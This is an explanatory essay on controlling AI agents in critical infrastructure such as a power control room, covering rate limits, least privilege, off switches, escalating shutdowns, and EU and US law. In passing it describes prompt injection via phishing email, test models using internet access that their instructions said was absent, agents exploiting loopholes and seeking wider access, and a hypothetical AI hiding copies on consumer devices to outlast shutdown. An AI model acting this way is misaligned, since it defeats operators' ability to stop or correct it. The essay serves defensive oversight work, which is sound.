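Suppose a regional electricity company wants an AI agent to help run its control room. When a storm brings down a line, the agent works out which circuit breakers to open and close so that as few customers as possible lose power. An operator could check and enter each command, or the company could let the agent send commands itself. Engineers can limit the damage from a bad command without knowing whether the agent is misaligned, mistaken or following an attacker's instructions.

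### Engineering safeguards

If an agent cannot change the settings of protective relays, the relays limit the damage it can do to equipment, but not the disruption to customers' supply. A protective device can also lose its independence without anyone noticing. In 2017, attackers put malicious code on the emergency shutdown controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They could reach the controllers over the plant's network, and staff had left a key switch in the position that allows new programs to be loaded. The attack was discovered because a fault made the controllers shut the plant down.

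Limits on the rate and size of actions give people time to respond. Suppose each breaker supplies 2,000 homes, the agent wrongly opens one every ten seconds, and staff need 12 minutes to stop it. In that time it will open 72 breakers and cut off 144,000 homes. If a separate fixed-rule program lets the agent open only three breakers an hour, 6,000 homes lose power.

But at three an hour, the agent could still open all 72 in a day if nobody noticed, so the company should also cap how many customers can be without power because of the agent. If it runs ten agents, they need a shared limit. Storms are harder to handle because they can require dozens of legitimate commands an hour. Operators may then raise the limit just when the agent is busiest and they have least time to watch it.

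Least privilege would have prevented the deletion by Amazon's Kiro agent, but it cannot prevent misuse of the permissions an agent needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a prompt injection attack in which hidden instructions in a phishing email make an email-monitoring agent download malware. An agent that reads contractors' emails should therefore not also control breakers. CISA and its partners also say that logs should record an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from those of staff.

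Staged rollout limits how many places a new fault can reach. The agencies recommend trying the AI on test equipment, then on realistic systems that include physical hardware, and only then on the live network. The company could begin with ten substations and have software restore the old system if errors exceed a threshold.

Such a trial can easily miss rare faults. If a fault appears on one substation-day in 1,000, a 30-day trial at ten substations has only a 26% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). A 95% chance would require about 3,000 substation-days, or 300 days at the same ten sites. Automatic reversal restores the software but does not repair any damage the software has already caused.

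Rehearsed manual operation shortens an outage when everything else has failed, but it is usually hard to carry out at scale. If 300 substations need a visit, each visit takes 45 minutes including travel, and the company has 20 crews, they will need more than 11 hours to finish. A drill at one substation on a quiet morning would not reveal this. The company also has to check that crews can talk to the control room when the mobile network is down.

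### Apollo's framework in the control room

Stix and colleagues offer a way to decide what an agent should have before anyone connects it. They consider its deployment context (what the system is for and where it runs), its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world) and its permissions. An owner can control all three, but researchers still have a poor understanding of which of a model's capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control.

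The company first has to decide whether the deployment context is high-stakes, which it is here because the researchers include critical national infrastructure in that category. The company then has to look for possible cascading failures, partly by asking specialists to attack the system. They might find that one breaker supplies both a hospital and the phone mast that repair crews use.

The company asks whether the task needs each tool or type of access, and what else the agent could do with it. With a command link to the breakers, the agent could restore power quickly, but it could also make a line live while someone is repairing it.

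| What the agent could have | Does planning need it? | Worst plausible use | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of network readings | Yes | A plan based on false data | Allow, through a one-way link |
| The repair schedule | Yes | A plan that overlooks a crew | Allow reading only, while crews fit their own locks and earth the line |
| A command link to the breakers | No | A blackout, or a live line under repair | Withhold at first |
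| Email and internet access | No | Following an attacker's instructions | Withhold |
| The power to change user accounts | No | Granting itself more access or locking out staff | Withhold permanently |

Finally, the researchers apply the principle of least privilege to the agent's permissions. Giving an agent more permissions often reduces human oversight, so the company should weigh the benefits against that loss. They also warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access. The company could reduce this risk by requiring approval from someone who does not work with the agent.

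Removing an AI agent's means of doing something is usually safer than withholding permission to do it. In Anthropic's security tests, the instructions described an environment without internet access, but a connection existed and the models used it. An agent with no link to the circuit breakers can't send them a command, however it interprets its instructions. It could still persuade an operator to send one, so a program with fixed rules should check each plan.

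The framework does not depend on predicting an AI's aims, so it is practical now. It does not address AI that attackers bring with them, and the researchers expect commercial pressure to widen access over time. If the agent plans well for a year, the company will be tempted to add the command link. The company should then repeat the whole analysis, because a good planning record is weak evidence of how safely the agent would operate breakers.

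### The off switch

Engineers can easily build the off switch that most voters want, at least for a single agent on known machines. Staff can revoke its credentials, stop its program and close its connections, using equipment the agent cannot reach.

Deciding to use the switch becomes harder once other people depend on the agent. A manager who notices odd behaviour might reason as follows:

stop the agent if chance of serious harm × cost of that harm > cost of stopping

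If a serious failure would cost £100 million and stopping the agent would cost £2 million in delays and emergency staffing, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 2%. If practised staff can take over for £100,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Managers with a good fallback can therefore act on much weaker suspicions. In practice they may wait longer, because the cost of stopping is certain and they may never be able to prove that it prevented anything.

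A company that rents an AI model may also not control the most important off switch. If 1,000 organisations rent the same model, each can disconnect only itself. The provider can stop the model for all of them, but may not know which hospitals or power companies this would harm.

A distributed system may have no single off switch. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, each of them can run a copy, and nobody can stop every copy at once. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical AI that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when the authorities become less vigilant. Switching off one data centre might not stop such an AI, although it would need access to a great many devices and might run very slowly.

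### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents and escalating measures for adversaries. The circuit breakers, like trading halts or emergency reactor shutdowns, interrupt a process quickly and are easy to reset. The escalating measures need authorisation at progressively higher levels and stay in place until investigators are confident that the AI is no longer a threat.

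| Class | Against accidents | Against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restrictions on infrastructure | Kill switches, isolated environments, human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

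If a circuit breaker fails, Gruetzemacher wants it to leave systems disconnected. In the control room, that should mean disconnecting the agent from the breakers while keeping customers connected to the grid. Automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so damaging. Gruetzemacher says a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

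Cutting the power might also hurt people before it stopped the AI, because data centres' diesel generators can outlast the batteries in mobile masts. Officials would have to shut down the generators too, probably while losing mobile service themselves. Shutting down networks would interrupt payments and make it harder for responders to coordinate. Gruetzemacher also cites RAND research suggesting that a complete global network shutdown would be particularly difficult.

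If officials contained an adversarial AI but restored the networks before removing it, they could have to contain it again. Gruetzemacher suggests replacing the affected equipment in the worst cases, but doubts that governments would do so unless the damage had been extreme.

The paper's most practical recommendation is to make shutdowns less harmful beforehand, for example by protecting supplies of food and medicine and building spare capacity into the power system. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown they needed, just as a control-room manager is when there is a fallback.

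### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

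If an operator stops the electricity company's agent halfway through a series of commands, some customers may be left without power for no reason. For the agent to stop in a "safe state", the company has to decide beforehand whether the agent should finish the current step, reverse it or hand over to an operator.

Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks and the system's autonomy, and supervisors must be able to remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't set a maximum response time. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggested that awareness alone may do little to reduce automation bias.

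The duty is law but does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products as a safety component, the date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay for stand-alone systems mainly to the lack of finished technical standards that companies could use to show compliance.

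Systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private electricity company could therefore install its agent in November 2027 and avoid Article 14 as long as it made no significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Infrastructure AI counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure (which includes data centres and public phone networks), road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used solely for convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the resulting test in the Commission's draft guidelines "a narrow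 gateway".

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples based on the draft guidelines. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, as is a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. A system that only warns the control room of a likely outage is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several. A system that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability.

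By these examples, the high-risk rules would probably apply to the electricity company's agent if it operated breakers, because a wrong command could endanger a repair crew, but probably not if it only suggested plans. Operators can follow bad advice, though, so a distinction based on whether AI advises or acts can miss that risk.

The same agent in a railway control room would come under different rules. Under the AI Act's amended scope, Article 14 does not apply directly to products governed by certain sector laws, including those on rail and aviation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawmakers instead amended the rail directive so that future rail rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account, according to the European Commission's *Article 106*. Until those rules exist, European railways must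 rely mainly on existing safety law.

Payment systems are also outside the Act's infrastructure category. Banks, insurers and payment companies instead come under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA covers their computer systems, whether or not those systems use AI, and makes a firm's management body bear "the ultimate responsibility" for managing the risk.

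Under DORA, most firms must test critical systems and continuity plans at least once a year and have an exit plan for any supplier that supports a critical function. Their first report of a major incident is due within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. Larger firms must also undergo simulated attacks, generally every three years. In November 2025, European supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical enough to oversee directly. DORA does not require a person to approve an AI agent's payments, but a bank that could not continue without the agent would have trouble complying with DORA.

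### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires human oversight of AI in privately run infrastructure. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Frontier Act would regulate the developers of advanced models, but neither has become law. A 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI, which includes safety-critical functions of power grids and traffic control. An agency's chief AI officer can waive this requirement.

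Older sector rules do more. NERC's mandatory standards require certified people in the control rooms that run the high-voltage grid. They also require a backup for the control rooms' main functions and a yearly test of the plan for using it. The standards do not mention AI agents, but a company would violate them if it replaced all its certified operators with one. They mostly do not cover local distribution networks, which states regulate.

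States have also begun to regulate AI. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that halted a bank's payments for six hours would not qualify on that ground. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

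Both laws mainly cover companies that develop AI models, not the power companies or banks that use them. Montana's 2025 law, by contrast, requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, though only after deploying the system. State rules may not last, because a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

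### Official advice and evidence of compliance

The most detailed instructions for infrastructure operators, published by CISA and its partners in December 2025, are only advice. The agencies advised operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and to update existing emergency plans to cover AI failures and ways to bypass or replace the AI. They wrote, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They also acknowledged that most international AI standards were written for office computing and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards used for physical equipment.

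On 29 April 2026, CISA and other US departments published a guide to applying "zero trust" to operational technology (CISA, 2026). Zero trust means checking every user and device, even those already inside the network. Two days later, agencies from five countries released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of those agencies, summarised the advice as deploying agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks.

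In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that agents may find loopholes that achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended. It recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions. California's grid operator already uses agents every night, which tests how far such advice can be applied.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Public evidence of compliance |
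|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable | None possible yet |
| DORA | Binding | In a voluntary trial in 2024, 6.5% of about 1,000 firms' registers of suppliers passed every data check |
| NERC standards | Binding | Published penalties, including $10 million in 2019 for 127 violations of security standards |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding | Major developers have published safety plans, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they follow them |
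| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Advice | No count of how many operators follow it |

The DORA result is less alarming than it looks, because the trial took place before the law applied and many registers failed only a few checks. The NERC penalty shows that inspectors find violations, but it doesn't show how common violations are. Binding rules can also fail when they are needed, as they did at Knight Capital and Optus.

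Far more British financial firms have an AI policy than report monitoring their AI continuously. A regulator can probably get a policy document by asking for it, but it would have to watch a drill to find out whether staff can stop an AI agent in time.

### The case against heavy oversight rules

Businesses complain that such rules bring delay and uncertainty, and EU lawmakers partly agreed. They acknowledged in the Omnibus that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rail industry association UNIFE (2025) made a similar complaint about the Cyber Resilience Act, warning that changing approved projects could disrupt rail services for years. UNIFE represents companies that would bear the cost, and its warning was not about AI oversight. But railway contracts last for years, so rules that change midway can be expensive.

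Human oversight is also expensive. Staffing one control-room position around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and people need holidays. At £70,000 each, the position costs £350,000 a year. If drills show that these supervisors catch only a fifth of dangerous commands, the company might prevent more harm by spending the money on an automatic limit and crews who can restore power. A rule requiring constant human approval could prevent that choice. Green's objection that oversight rules can give false assurance is another argument against such a rule.

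The strongest objection is that some automation is safer than people. In 2008, a train driver in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and caused a collision that killed 25 people. Congress then ordered railways to install positive train control on many lines. This system brakes a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. Railways missed the original 2015 deadline and finished in 2020.

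In May 2015, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. Positive train control, which automatically brakes a speeding train, was not yet working on that stretch of track, and US investigators concluded that it would have prevented the accident. A law that let drivers override such a system whenever they liked would make passengers less safe. Waymo's crash record supports a similar argument for cars.

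Positive train control is a good reason not to require human approval for everything, but it gives little support for trusting an AI agent with a power grid. It has one narrow task, follows fixed rules and stops the train, which is usually safe. The agent in the control room chooses among thousands of possible plans, and disconnecting customers is unsafe for someone who relies on a ventilator at home. The company would need evidence from many storms and faults that the agent works at least as safely as human staff before a regulator let the agent operate breakers without an operator.
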